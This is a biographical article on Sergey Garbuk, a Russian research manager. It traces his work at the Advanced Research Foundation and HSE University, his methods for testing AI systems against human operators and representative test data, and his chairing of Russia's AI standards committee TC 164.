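# Sergey Garbuk: career from Russia's Advanced Research Foundation to HSE University

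## Education and work at the Advanced Research Foundation

Sergey Vladimirovich Garbuk is a Russian engineer and research manager who specialises in testing artificial intelligence and setting standards for it. He trained as a radio engineer at a Soviet military school and worked in the 2010s for the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that funds high-risk defence research. In 2018 he moved to HSE University in Moscow, where he manages research projects. Since 2019 he has chaired Technical Committee 164, which prepares Russia's national standards for AI.

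HSE University's undated staff profile *Sergey Garbuk* lists three qualifications. In 1987 he took a degree in radio engineering at the Mozhaisky Military Engineering Institute, a Leningrad school for engineer officers that is now the Mozhaisky Military Space Academy. In 1993 he became a Candidate of Sciences, the first Russian research degree and roughly equal to a PhD. The Math-Net.Ru publications index entry *Garbuk, Sergei Vladimirovich* gives the field of that degree as technical sciences, the Russian heading for engineering. In 2004 he took a degree in public administration at the Russian Academy of Public Administration, a school attached to the presidency that trains state officials.

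The profile lists no employer before 2018, so it is unclear what Garbuk did in the years after Mozhaisky or whether he served as an officer. The profile also omits the Advanced Research Foundation, although his published work on AI began there.

### How the foundation works

President Vladimir Putin sent parliament the bill to create the Advanced Research Foundation (in Russian *Fond perspektivnykh issledovaniy*, or FPI) in June 2012, and the founding law, No. 174-FZ, is dated 16 October 2012. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, told Mind Matters (2020) that the foundation started work in 2013. He compared its mission of developing breakthrough technologies and proving concepts, whether or not the armed forces ever field the results, to that of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research.

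The law directs the foundation to pursue research whose success is highly uncertain. In an interview, Электроника's *Планирование развития отрасли и выстраивание эффективных кооперационных цепочек* (2025), director-general Maksim Vakshtein said its projects usually fall between levels 3 and 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a basic principle observed) to 9 (a system proven in use). The foundation starts by defining the concept, checking its feasibility and estimating the risks, and it stops at a demonstration prototype. The science ministry and the Russian Science Foundation fund the basic research that comes before this work, and the Defence Ministry, the industry ministry and other departments issue contracts for the full engineering development that follows.

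Those later contracts are the reason for a separate funder. Once a ministry has held its tender and approved the specification, the contractor must meet every requirement in it, so a team that discovers halfway through that its approach is wrong cannot try another. Vakshtein said that the foundation lets teams change approach and relieves them of the main risks, but that it does not fund pure science, since a project has to end with a working technology and a set of samples that demonstrate it. As an example, he said that reproducing the technology behind a foreign electronic component can be a hard scientific problem even with the part in hand.

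By 2025 the foundation also hosted a committee that advises the industry ministry on which electronics projects to support. The committee prefers projects with many likely users but makes exceptions for niche technologies that matter to defence. Vakshtein advised developers to find a customer before they apply. This gives some idea of how the foundation's managers judge proposals, but it is weak evidence of how anyone there chose AI projects in 2016 or 2017, because it dates from well after Garbuk's time and concerns the ministry's money.

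Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, placed the foundation under the Military-Industrial Commission, which reports directly to the president. The foundation is not a department of the Defence Ministry, which is instead the likely buyer of whatever the foundation proves possible. Its planned projects, Bendett wrote, included AI prototypes for recognising images, analysing complex data, absorbing new knowledge and imitating human thought. His article from three months earlier, *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (2018), mentioned a project already under way, in which the foundation used an unmanned ground vehicle called Nerekhta to test AI that cooperates with other ground and aerial machines.

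### Garbuk's position

In the journal article *Intelligent automated tools for theme-based data processing used in security systems*, Garbuk (2017) gave his affiliation as "Foundation for Advanced Research, Moscow", one of several English versions of the foundation's name. HSE University's publications catalogue lists the article under its Russian title, *Интеллектуальные автоматизированные средства тематической обработки информации в системах безопасности*, which links the manager at HSE to the author at the foundation.

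Accounts of his career describe him as deputy director-general of the foundation. The 2017 article lists the foundation as his affiliation but gives no job title, so it does not confirm this. Neither the article nor the HSE profile shows when he joined the foundation, which department he oversaw or which projects he ran. He began work at HSE in 2018.

Because so little is on record, remarks by other people at the foundation can easily be misattributed to Garbuk. Its director, Andrei Grigoriev, predicted in 2016 that robots and drones would fight future wars, a remark that Bendett quoted at the event recorded in CNAS's *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI*. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* attributes another often-quoted statement, that military robots will eventually supplant human fighters, to the foundation's deputy director and dates it to 2020.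 Garbuk had been at HSE since 2018, so the statement should not be credited to him based on the job title alone.

Three papers from 2016 and 2017 provide better evidence of his own position. They cover security work in a broad sense, such as surveillance, emergencies and interpreting aerial photographs, and contain little about weapons.

### The human operator as yardstick

The earliest and most informative of these papers, *Перспективы применения интеллектуальных технологий для решения задач безопасности* ("Prospects for applying intelligent technologies to security tasks"; Garbuk, 2016), lists no affiliation, but its subject and vocabulary match those of the 2017 article, and one of its examples is a foundation project.

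He started with the problem of too much data. One outdoor surveillance camera, he wrote, produces about 25 gigabytes a day, and a drone produces about 6 gigabytes in 15 minutes. The number of internet-connected devices in Russia had roughly tripled between 2010 and 2015, to 331 million. Conventional software could not interpret all this data. Security data are incomplete and situations vary too much to list in advance, so a program cannot search through all the possibilities. The objects under observation are also too complex to model exactly, and terrorists and criminals try to defeat the sensors.

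People therefore had to do the work, including guards watching video screens, analysts interpreting satellite photographs, and analysts reading blogs to gauge public opinion, who have to recognise sarcasm. More data required more operators, and the supply of operators is limited. Garbuk considered volunteers as a partial remedy and pointed to a foundation project, team112.ru, that recruited members of the public to help spot threats connected with emergencies. He expected volunteers to be of limited help because they are also scarce, nobody can guarantee the quality of their work, and secrecy rules often keep them from seeing the material.

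His solution was an "artificial operator", meaning an automated system that processes security information at least as well as a person does. He sorted the tasks for such a system into three classes and admitted that the borders between them were largely artificial:

- Pattern recognition includes transcribing spontaneous speech, identifying people by face, gait or gesture, and picking out objects against a confusing background.
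- Knowledge extraction includes translation that copes with metaphor, the detection of irony, and conversation good enough to pass the Turing test, in which a person cannot tell the machine from a human partner.
- Intelligent control covers decisions in unforeseen situations. Garbuk also put here the task of judging a person's intentions from an unfinished action and identifying in advance people who mean to break the law.

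Garbuk also argued in the paper that an intelligent decision is never exact in the mathematical sense, but is the best decision given somebody's ranked interests. Two operators with different values will decide differently, and so will one operator whose values change over the years, which is natural in people but often unacceptable in security work. An artificial operator would need values too, but he held that they would be stable, free of subjective influence and, most importantly, completely understandable. People would still set the goals and make the final decision.

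This is the weakest part of his argument. Garbuk gave no method for writing values into a machine or for checking that they are the intended ones, and a system that learns from examples has no readable list of its values. The division of labour is also less clear than he suggested. If cameras produce more images than people can watch, and the artificial operator decides which ones to pass on, the person who makes the final decision sees only what the machine has selected.

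Garbuk was cautious about the state of the art, counting only three of the many problems that AI researchers had set themselves over 60 years as solved: a computer's win over a Connecticut draughts champion in 1962, Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo's victory over the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015. He attributed these successes to hardware that had become fast enough for search algorithms, and thought they had little practical value in themselves. His explanation fits Deep Blue much better than AlphaGo, which used neural networks trained on games to choose which moves to search. The 2016 paper thus left out the technique that was about to transform most of the recognition tasks it listed.

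Garbuk blamed the slow progress partly on a lack of coordination among the many disciplines involved, from mathematics to physiology, and on theorists taking too little account of advances in microelectronics. He also complained that developers used the word "intelligent" loosely, applying it to systems because they adapted or learned or, in extreme cases, because they had a friendly interface.

Garbuk's remedy was to measure how well AI systems perform. The paper sets out a programme that begins with an agreed list of security tasks and a performance standard for each. Researchers would then measure how well a qualified human operator performs the same tasks and define when a machine has matched that operator. Garbuk treated this match as the formal criterion for having created an AI system. Standard test data and purpose-built test stands would let buyers compare rival products with one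 another and with the human standard. The programme also covers the automatic generation of training data, simulated environments in which artificial operators could learn, and standard models of threats and intruders. The intruder models would have to imitate intelligent behaviour, since a real intruder is a person or is controlled by one.

He wanted one institution to run nearly all of this, because many agencies had the same problem. The security service and the police look for suspects' faces in crowds, bailiffs look for people who evade court orders, and border guards, customs officers and prison staff check identities at their own checkpoints. Garbuk proposed a special "competence centre" to serve them all. It would be built into Safe City, a programme for urban monitoring and emergency response whose concept the government had approved in December 2014. He expected the centre to reduce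 the number of operators, speed up processing and lower running costs. The passages of the paper that argue for the centre cover efficiency but not how a shared facial recognition system would affect the people it identifies.

In 2017 Garbuk published two papers on measuring the quality of data processing. In the first, on automated data processing, he introduced quality indicators and criteria based on comparing an automated system's capabilities with an operator's performance on the same intellectual tasks. He concluded that intelligent tools had an advantage over existing systems. Later that year, in *Competitive quality assessment of intellectual data processing technologies*, Garbuk and Bakeev (2017) reviewed Russian and foreign competitions in data analysis and machine learning and proposed a method for rating data-processing technologies against the work of a human operator.

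Measuring a system against trained staff appeals to state customers because an official deciding whether to buy it needs only a test and the staff's score, not a theory of intelligence. The comparison works best where the right answer is known, such as whether a face belongs to a person on a list. In assessing the intentions of a stranger on a station platform, there is often no answer to check against, and a machine that matches the operator may repeat the operator's mistakes. Garbuk has also remarked that operators with different values decide differently, so somebody has to choose which operator sets the standard.

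### The March 2018 proposal

In March 2018 the foundation proposed that the Defence Ministry standardise AI development. Bendett reported four lines of work: image recognition, speech recognition, the control of autonomous military systems, and information support for a weapon's life cycle, from design through service to disposal. The first two are also prominent in Garbuk's 2016 list of security tasks. Bendett gave no technical detail, so his report does not show what the standards would have required of developers.

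Russia had little money for AI when the proposals were made. Bendett put the country's annual domestic investment at about 700 million roubles, or $12.5 million, against billions of dollars from American and Chinese companies. He thought the ministry's leaders could not outspend their rivals and hoped to compete through better organisation. That same month the ministry held a conference with the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences, and afterwards its officials released a ten-point plan. The plan included a consortium on big data and AI, a laboratory at the military's Era research campus in Anapa, and war games to study how AI would change operations.

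According to Bendett's summary, two of the plan's ten points gave work to the foundation. It was to draw up proposals with the Academy of Sciences for a National Center for Artificial Intelligence, which would support theoretical research and promising projects. It was also to work with the academy, the education ministry and the federal agency for scientific organisations to propose a system for checking whether "intellectual technologies" meet given requirements. Bendett noted that the plan was not yet an official roadmap and said it was unclear how quickly and successfully the authorities would carry it out.

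The checking system in particular resembles Garbuk's main recommendation in the 2016 paper, a central body to test what he called "intellectual technologies" against set requirements. It is unclear whether he wrote the foundation's contribution, because Bendett names him in neither article and the ideas may have been widely shared at the foundation by then. He may also have left the foundation before March 2018, since HSE University gives the year he arrived there but not the month.

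## Research management and research at HSE University

HSE University is a state university in Moscow that began as an economics school and now also works in computer science and engineering. Garbuk joined it in 2018, for unknown reasons. His job there was to find funders for research, whereas the Advanced Research Foundation, where he had worked earlier, funds research itself.

Garbuk was Director for Research Projects at HSE University and ran its Research Projects Office. According to an HSE profile that was online in November 2024, his duties were to analyse the market for research and analytical services, widen the range of customers and topics, and build up a portfolio of orders. During projects, he organised dealings between the customer and the departments doing the work. He also coordinated those departments' research more generally, the use of research results, and HSE's Centre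 for R&D Commercialisation and Technology Transfer. The profile gives no figures for orders or income, so it doesn't show how well the office did.

Alexey Masyutin, then head of HSE's AI Research Centre, described the last stage of this process in *From the Laboratory to the Market*, an HSE University interview dating from after August 2023. The AI centre's researchers develop algorithms and models, and the university's Legal Office helps them register the results as intellectual property. The result is often a component that another developer can build into a product. Specialists at the commercialisation centre then look for industrial partners and help the researchers turn the component into something that earns money.

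The rector's order of 9 August 2023 added more support through a scheme designed by Garbuk's office and five other HSE units. The scheme offers research teams an expert assessment of their results, a market analysis and money for a prototype. Under what HSE calls an "entrepreneurial privilege", the developers receive most of the licence revenue. Masyutin expected the AI centre to receive licence revenue too, but did not explain how the centre and the developers would divide it.

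The centre had 25 projects at the time. One of them, Data.Forecast, predicts demand for hotel rooms from more than 480 factors, including the weather and how far ahead guests book. HSE developed it with the company Novoye Servisnoe Bureau, and six hotels in the Leningrad Region and Karelia were using it. Masyutin put its accuracy at "up to 94%". He did not say how far ahead it forecast demand, or whether results from six hotels in two neighbouring regions would hold for a business hotel in Moscow. Garbuk researches how to test such claims, but Masyutin did not mention him, and Garbuk's part in individual projects is unclear.

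### The AI Research Centre and the end of the HSE post

Garbuk was also one of the ten members of the AI centre's Advisory Committee, according to a version of *Team*, HSE University's staff list for the centre. The committee, chaired by HSE's rector, Nikita Anisimov, sets the centre's development strategy, checks whether the centre is achieving its tasks and oversees its work.

Garbuk also sat on the Coordination Council, which manages the project teams, decides how they work together and sets the stages for carrying out the centre's plan. Its members include managers from Sberbank, Yandex and MTS AI, and the director of the commercialisation centre whose work Garbuk coordinated. The seat suited his job because the council brought researchers together with companies that might use their results. There is no record of which projects he supported there.

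This version of the list was still online in September 2026 and gives Masyutin as the centre's director. Another version of HSE University's *Team*, from April 2026, gives Alexey Naumov as director and doesn't mention the committee or the council. The April version is probably the current one despite its earlier date, because the version online in September still lists Naumov as head of fundamental research and Garbuk as Director for Research Projects, a post he had apparently left by then.

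Garbuk's later affiliations suggest that he left the HSE post around the turn of 2025, although he may have kept some smaller role at the university. *Decomposition method of functional characteristics of artificial intelligence systems* (Garbuk, 2025), published in that year's first issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making*, lists his affiliations as the standards committee he chairs and VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for scientific and technical information, but not HSE. In May 2025 OpenSanctions, a database that republishes Russia's official company register, listed him as VINITI's acting director. He had the same title on 11 December 2025, according to Институт развития информационного общества's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference* (2025), a notice about a conference session he moderated. Two articles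 from 2026 list him as director.

### Intellimetry and trust

Garbuk continued to publish while he managed research. In 2017 he had proposed rating data-processing technologies against a human operator. In October 2018, at a conference in Limassol, Cyprus, he proposed a separate discipline for measuring AI systems, which he called "Applied Intellimetry".

Garbuk's conference paper *Intellimetry as a way to ensure AI trustworthiness* (2018) is about how to confirm that an AI system meets its requirements. He wrote that trustworthiness matters particularly when people use AI for practical tasks, and he formally set out basic concepts and problems for the new discipline of intellimetry.

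It makes sense to treat AI separately here because a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote and a tester can check one by one. Testers learn about a model mostly by running it on more examples, and their choice of examples affects the result.

In 2020 Garbuk published a seven-page article that Math-Net.Ru lists as *The features of using the concept of "trust" in the area of artificial intelligence*. Trust is a user's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, and people can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. Intellimetry concerns trustworthiness, which a laboratory can test. In 2026 Garbuk returned to user trust as one of the things to be measured.

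Two short conference papers from 2023 are about risk. In *Задачи информационной безопасности систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Information security tasks for AI systems"), Garbuk discussed scientific, technical and regulatory problems specific to machine learning. He considered two kinds of harm, malfunction and unauthorized access to a system's data. An attacker might, for example, cause a malfunction by adding mislabelled images to the training data or recover patients' records from a trained medical model, and a test on clean data would reveal neither problem.

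The other paper, *Стандартизация как механизм устранения рисков при создании и применении систем искусственного интеллекта*, presents standardisation as a mechanism for eliminating the risks of creating and using AI systems. That is a strong claim, because a test required by a standard reduces risk only if it catches the failures that matter and somebody acts on the result. His next paper was about the quality of such tests.

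### Test data as a measuring instrument

Garbuk, Shamina and Yashin (2024), in *Метрологическая модель процесса оценивания функциональных характеристик систем искусственного интеллекта*, described AI testing in terms of metrology, the science of measurement. They argued that the test data set serves as a measuring instrument. It measures a functional characteristic of the system, such as the share of objects the system recognises correctly. Like any instrument, it has an error, which depends on how well the data represent the conditions in which the customer will use the system.

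Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A city wants a camera system that detects at least 90% of the pedestrians at a crossing. The system on offer detects 95% of them by day and 70% at night. The tester has mostly daytime images, with 90% taken by day and 10% at night, so the system scores

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

and passes. At the real crossing, half of the pedestrians come after dark. The detection rate there is

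0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

and the system falls well short of the requirement. The test set has overstated its performance by 10 percentage points.

In general, the error from unrepresentative data is the sum of (*t*ₖ − *p*ₖ) × *a*ₖ over all conditions, where *a*ₖ is the system's score under condition *k*, *t*ₖ is that condition's share of the test data and *p*ₖ is its share in real use. This formula is simplified for the example and is not Garbuk's, but it shows why a bigger test set may not help. Chance alone adds an uncertainty of about 0.8 percentage points to the score with 1,000 images and about 0.3 with 10,000. The 10-point error stays the same as long as nine images in ten come from daytime.

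The tester therefore has to know which conditions matter. For a camera, lighting clearly does, but rain, crowds, camera height and people's clothing could too, and nobody can test every combination. To help testers choose, Garbuk's 2025 article on decomposition proposed a classification of elementary intellectual functions, modelled on the functional structure of human intelligence. All functions in one class would share the same requirements for how widely the test conditions must vary. A tester would break the task down into these functions and look up the conditions for each, instead of starting afresh with every product.

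This would save a lot of work if it succeeds, but it assumes that a classification based on human abilities also fits machines. Machines can fail in ways that people do not. A neural network can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice, and a tester using a list of conditions drawn from human vision would have no reason to check for such changes. In his earlier work, Garbuk used the human operator to set the pass mark. Here human intelligence also determines what the tester examines, so a mismatch between people and machines would be a more serious problem.

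Garbuk, Shamina and Yashin proposed checking the data set itself with models that use reference data sets, an assessment of how representative the test data are, and reference machine-learning algorithms. In the pedestrian example, a tester could compare the images with a trusted reference collection, or compare the share of images from each condition with the share at the crossing. A tester could also run an algorithm whose real detection rate is known. If it scores 10 points above that rate on the new images, the images are probably too easy.

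These checks are difficult because each needs a trustworthy reference. The standard weights used in physical metrology stay nearly constant for decades, but a reference collection of street scenes goes out of date as vehicles, cameras and clothing change. It also stops being a fair test if developers get hold of it and train their systems on it.

Once the tester has a score and an estimate of its error, the customer can decide whether to use the system under the planned conditions. In the example, the city should not buy the camera system for use around the clock. It could accept the system for daytime use only, where 95% meets the requirement, add street lighting and test again, or ask the developer to collect more night images. On this view, a test result is permission to use a system under stated conditions, which is more useful to a buyer than a general verdict that the system is good.

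### The March 2025 presentation

Garbuk combined this work in a talk on a methodology for managing the quality of AI-based information systems. He gave it to a working group of the scientific and technical council at the Russian Institute of Standardization, which reported the talk on 25 March 2025 (Российский институт стандартизации, 2025). Denis Mironov, the institute's director-general, chaired the meeting.

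In the talk, Garbuk said his principles would yield representative estimates of a system's quality and help people decide objectively whether to use it in given conditions. He said they would also help justify a sensible set of measures for bringing a system up to the required level. He named transport, healthcare, education, agriculture and mechanical engineering as fields of use.

Council members rated the research highly, saying it would reduce the labour needed to certify AI systems, make quality estimates more accurate and shorten the average time needed to develop standards and introduce them in industry. The institute's report contains no measurements of these gains. Its staff also had a stake in a favourable assessment, because the main results had gone into a national programme of AI standards to 2030 that the institute was helping to carry out.

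Garbuk was a Candidate of Sciences at the time of the talk. Both of his 2026 articles still list that degree, so he does not appear to have defended a doctorate since.

### A single index of quality

Garbuk wrote the two 2026 articles, which apply his approach to computer vision, with D. E. Sharova, a division head in Moscow's city IT department. The earlier one, *Методы оценки качества систем компьютерного зрения* (Sharova and Garbuk, 2026), reviews existing ways of judging such systems. Sharova and Garbuk concluded that even very accurate systems can perform badly in use if the incoming data, the shooting conditions or the preparation of the images change. They wanted testers to record "significant operational factors", such as the type of data, the equipment and the way users work.

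The follow-up, *Комплексная динамическая оценка качества систем компьютерного зрения* (Sharova and Garbuk, 2026), proposes rating a computer vision system with a single index, *Q*, that runs from 0 to 1. The index combines indicators such as accuracy, robustness to changes in the data, transparency and trust, effects on users and organisations, and economic efficiency. The tester converts each indicator to a common scale and weights it by importance before combining them. Repeating the calculation over time gives a curve, *Q*(*t*), and a fall in the curve is a warning that the system is getting worse. Sharova and Garbuk intended the method for certification tests and for monitoring systems already in use.

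There is no known published criticism of Garbuk's method, and other researchers have rarely cited his earlier work. In 2024 Math-Net.Ru, which covers only some journals, counted one citation for his 2017 paper with Bakeev and one for the 2020 article on trust. However, simple arithmetic shows a weakness in his index, *Q*. Suppose *Q* is a weighted average, the simplest way to combine indicators. The weights and scores below are again invented.

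| Indicator | Weight | Score at launch | Score six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Transparency and trust | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Effect on users and organisation | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Economic efficiency | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ***Q*** | | **0.74** | **0.74** |

The system has become less accurate while its users have come to trust it more, yet *Q* has not changed. This is dangerous because people who trust a system check its output less often. Requiring a minimum score for each indicator would make the problem visible, as would requiring testers to publish the separate scores next to the total.

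Somebody also has to choose the weights in *Q*. A hospital and its insurer may disagree about how much accuracy matters compared with cost, so the same system could pass under one's weights and fail under the other's. The weights are a ranking of interests, like those in Garbuk's 2016 paper, and measurement cannot determine whose ranking to use.

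## Chairing Russia's AI standards committee

Garbuk has chaired Technical Committee 164 (TC 164) since 2019. The committee brings together companies, universities and state bodies to examine draft AI standards. It works under Rosstandart, the federal agency for technical regulation and metrology, which decides whether to approve each draft.

Rosstandart set up the committee by order No. 1732 of 25 July 2019, and the members first met on 6 August. Garbuk's slides for that meeting, *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (2019), list the Russian Venture Company (RVC), a state-backed technology investor, as the secretariat. The first secretary came from the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre in Moscow. The committee had to coordinate with nine older committees, including those for cryptography, biometrics and health informatics.

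Garbuk gave the members three reasons why AI needed standards. Customers would not trust AI systems with important tasks unless their quality was guaranteed. There was also no standard way to compare systems with one another or with a qualified human operator, a problem that had been the subject of his papers since 2016. Finally, developers used different data formats, which made AI hard to fit into existing computer systems.

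One slide lists the state armaments programme among those the committee would work with. Garbuk gave no details and did not mention the Advanced Research Foundation's March 2018 proposal to standardise military AI. Under the 2015 federal standardisation law (No. 162-FZ), the government sets a separate procedure for defence products, so the committee's published standards are a poor guide to the rules for weapons.

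### From proposal to national standard

Anton Shalaev, the head of Rosstandart, told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) that his agency does not initiate standards itself. Any interested party can propose one, including a manufacturer, a seller or a government body.

The next steps appear in the charter of another committee, Rosstandart's *Положение о техническом комитете по стандартизации «Судостроение» (ТК 005)* (2023), which covers shipbuilding. It is a reasonable guide to TC 164 because the law tells new committees to base their charters on a common model, and both committees follow the same general standard, GOST R 1.1-2020. A draft usually goes through these stages:

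1. Committee members vote on which proposals to submit for the national standardisation programme, the state's plan of work.
2. An organisation writes the first draft. The law allows any participant in standardisation to do this, including a member of the committee.
3. The secretariat publishes the draft and sends it to the members, who comment on it.
4. Once the developer has a final version, the secretariat checks it against the drafting rules and the members vote. Members with no interest in using the standard may abstain.
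5. The chair decides whether the members have reached consensus, and the committee sends Rosstandart its opinion.
6. Rosstandart approves the document as a GOST R, the label of a Russian national standard, or as a preliminary national standard, which applies for a limited period while users gain experience with it.

Yakov Shpunt described TC 164 near the end of this process in an undated report for ComNews, a Russian technology news site. The committee had published final versions of ten drafts, seven on medical technology and three on basic terms. Members had until 11 May to review two of the terminology drafts. Shpunt wrote that many experts saw the lack of agreed standards, even for terms, as one of the main obstacles to developing AI.

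Under the shipbuilding charter, the chair sets the committee's strategy, runs its meetings, assigns drafts to subcommittees and approves the subcommittees' leaders. His most important power is to decide, at the fifth stage, whether an objection is a fundamental disagreement and whether the draft has consensus despite it. For example, a hospital might object that a draft test for diagnostic software uses scans from only one make of scanner.

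Garbuk cannot approve a national standard, admit a member or expel one. Rosstandart does these things, and it can also supervise efforts to reach consensus, replace the chair or move the secretariat to another organisation. Members who think a decision is improper can appeal. The law provides for an appeals commission, but it is part of Rosstandart and gives its opinion to the agency's head, so it offers limited protection against a chair the agency supports.

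Since December 2020, the law has also let committees approve one kind of document, a technical specification for innovative products, without waiting for Rosstandart.

### The standard on trust

In slides from August 2019, Garbuk listed a planned standard on ways to ensure trust in AI systems, with the Research Institute of Certification as its developer and December 2020 as the target date. This apparently became GOST R 59276-2020, "Artificial intelligence systems. Methods for ensuring trust". The 2020 in its number is the year of approval, so the draft seems to have kept to schedule.

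A companion standard on classifying AI systems had the same developer and target date. It took effect on 1 March 2021, according to the catalogue entry *ГОСТ Р 59277-2020*. No public record exists of members' comments or votes on the trust standard, or of what Garbuk contributed to its wording.

His slides do show what he meant by trust when the work began. He called a system trustworthy if it met three conditions:

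- It performs a given task above a set threshold, for example no worse than a qualified operator.
- It poses no unacceptable threat to its users, other people or the environment.
- It meets the first two conditions, with a stated probability, under all possible operating conditions.

He contrasted this with approaches that build trust mainly through the development process, by making systems transparent, explainable and robust. His example was IBM's 2018 proposal that suppliers publish a declaration of conformity for their AI. He instead proposed comparing each system with a human operator, as in his earlier papers, and certifying any that met the requirements. A buyer can check a test result more easily than a supplier's account of its own methods. But the third condition is very demanding, because no test set can contain every situation that a system will encounter.

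Garbuk also limited the use of human performance as a standard for AI systems in a way that his 2016 paper had not. He distinguished systems that replace an operator, mostly by processing what people can see or hear, from systems that handle data that human senses are poorly suited to. A radiologist's performance can set the minimum standard for a system that reads X-rays, but human performance is not a useful standard for a system that finds patterns in thousands of simultaneous sensor readings.

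Other standards have since built on GOST R 59276. Slides from a 2024 event at Moscow State University show it among the references in a draft on the ethics of AI in healthcare, written by a diagnostics centre of Moscow's health department. The reference does not show how many developers follow the trust standard. Most Russian standards are voluntary, with exceptions including those for defence products and some road safety rules.

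### Russia's vote in SC 42

TC 164 is also the Russian counterpart of SC 42, the AI subcommittee run by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their joint committee on information technology decided to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017, almost two years before Russia had its own committee. TC 164 votes in SC 42 on Russia's behalf, and in 2019 it had a list of 52 experts who could work on SC 42 projects. The heads of SC 42's working groups that year came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan, China, Germany and South Korea.

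Russian participation later became substantial. In 2022, experts from five Russian institutions worked on 23 draft international standards, according to *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee*, a summary of TC 164's annual report by the Institute of the Information Society, a committee member. The number of drafts does not show how much the experts changed them.

TC 164 also brings international standards into the Russian system. By law, developers of national standards must base them on international ones, unless those do not suit Russian conditions or Russia opposed them. *ГОСТ Р 71476-2024*, for example, contains the requirements of SC 42's standard on AI concepts and terminology.

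Two more standards followed on 1 May 2026. One classifies the information that makes an AI system transparent (*National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS*, 2026). The other is about assessing an AI system's impact (*National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published*). TC 164 submitted both standards, which began as Russian translations of international standards from 2025. Neither standard fits Shalaev's statement in August 2026 that Russia standardises methods of testing AI and not the technology itself, though much of the committee's other work does.

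### Programmes and output

The committee grew quickly in its first years. Its working group on big data had 15 member organisations in September 2019, and the subcommittee that replaced it a year later had 37, according to *О деятельности ПК 02 «Данные» ТК 164 и планах на 2020-2021 годы* (2020) by Yuri Hohlov, the subcommittee's head.

Garbuk originally planned to turn all the working groups into subcommittees by 2021 and add others for particular fields, including medicine, transport and security, but the eventual changes were smaller. *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting*, another notice from the Institute of the Information Society, reports that at the meeting on 3 March 2022 Garbuk proposed bringing the committee into line with GOST R 1.1-2020. The committee closed its four remaining working groups, including the one on the quality of AI systems,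 and adjusted the membership of the healthcare, data and transport subcommittees.

At the same meeting, members discussed updating the 2021–2024 programme of AI standards. By the end of that year, the programme covered fields including education, air transport, construction and measuring instruments. TC 164 then had 63 member organisations. The committee counted 40 newly approved documents (26 national standards and 14 preliminary ones), which brought Russia's total to 68 AI standards.

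The members also produced 54 drafts in 2022. The federal budget paid for 46 of them, and organisations such as Yandex, HSE and ITMO University paid for the other eight. Of the 46, 22 were standards for measuring quality, with test data sets, 17 were original documents of other kinds, and seven adapted international standards. Garbuk's interest in measurement was thus prominent in the committee's work, although the state may have had its own reasons for funding such tests.

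This pattern differs from the American one he had described to the committee in 2019. In the United States, he said, private organisations write most of the standards, by consensus, while federal agencies state what they need and use the results in regulation and purchasing. State money helped Russia produce standards quickly, but it also makes their number a weak measure of demand, because a university with a state contract is paid even if nobody uses its draft, whereas a company that pays for a draft probably expects to use it.

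On 7 December 2022, Garbuk reported on the committee's results, tasks and problems at an extended committee meeting, according to the Russian Institute of Standardization, which did not describe the problems.

Later counts are harder to compare. The Moscow State University slides listed 76 standards in March 2024, of which 43 were national and 33 preliminary. In June 2025, Shalaev gave a figure of about 150 in TASS's *Russia among world leaders in standardization of AI technologies*, but did not break it down. The number of standards may have doubled in 15 months, or Rosstandart may have included documents that the earlier count left out.

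Shalaev told TASS that other countries had standardised the AI technologies themselves, while Russia had concentrated on testing them for specific uses. The next programme of AI standards runs to 2030 and, according to the Russian Institute of Standardization, uses the main results of Garbuk's research on quality management.

### Work with Shalaev and with India

Garbuk and Shalaev had already co-written a 2021 article on the future structure of Russia's national AI standards, in the journal *Standarty i kachestvo* ("Standards and Quality"). HSE University's publications catalogue lists the article without an abstract, so the entry does not show which structure they proposed.

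By 2024 the national standards fell into two groups, some for all industries and some for a single field such as clinical medicine, transport, education or satellite imaging. Garbuk had described a similar American division in 2019. Garbuk, who chairs TC 164, co-wrote the article with the man who now heads Rosstandart, the agency that supervises him. Close agreement between the two can speed up approvals, but it may also discourage committee members from appealing to Rosstandart against Garbuk.

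TC 164 also tried to agree with India on testing methods. In 2023 it signed a memorandum with the Chamber for Indo Russo Technology Collaboration and RUSSOFT, a Russian association of software developers. The three organisations then published white papers on checking that AI products used in healthcare and agriculture meet stated requirements (conformity assessment).

HSE University described their report in an undated article written before summer 2024. The report's five sections cover the two countries' shared aims, the tasks for AI in both industries, the products on sale in Russia and India, the relevant standards, and approaches to ethics. HSE researchers co-wrote it. The partners' next step was to be a pilot project to develop quality measures, including comparison with a human operator, that could lead to common Russian and Indian standards.

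Garbuk said that standard test methods and objective proof of compliance could remove barriers to using AI where a wrong decision threatens life, health or the environment. This is plausible for AI that identifies crop diseases, because a laboratory can confirm a disease from a leaf sample. But even under common rules, a medical diagnostic system tested in Moscow would need new test data from rural India, where clinics have different equipment and patients have different illnesses.

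The partners planned to present their first results at a BRICS meeting of national standards bodies in summer 2024, and later to open a joint testing laboratory and promote their methods internationally. It is unclear whether the pilot took place or the laboratory opened.

### HSE as developer and reviewer

While Garbuk worked at HSE University, the university wrote many of the drafts that his committee reviewed. HSE helped develop the standards newly approved by the end of 2022, and it also wrote drafts that year using federal money and its own.

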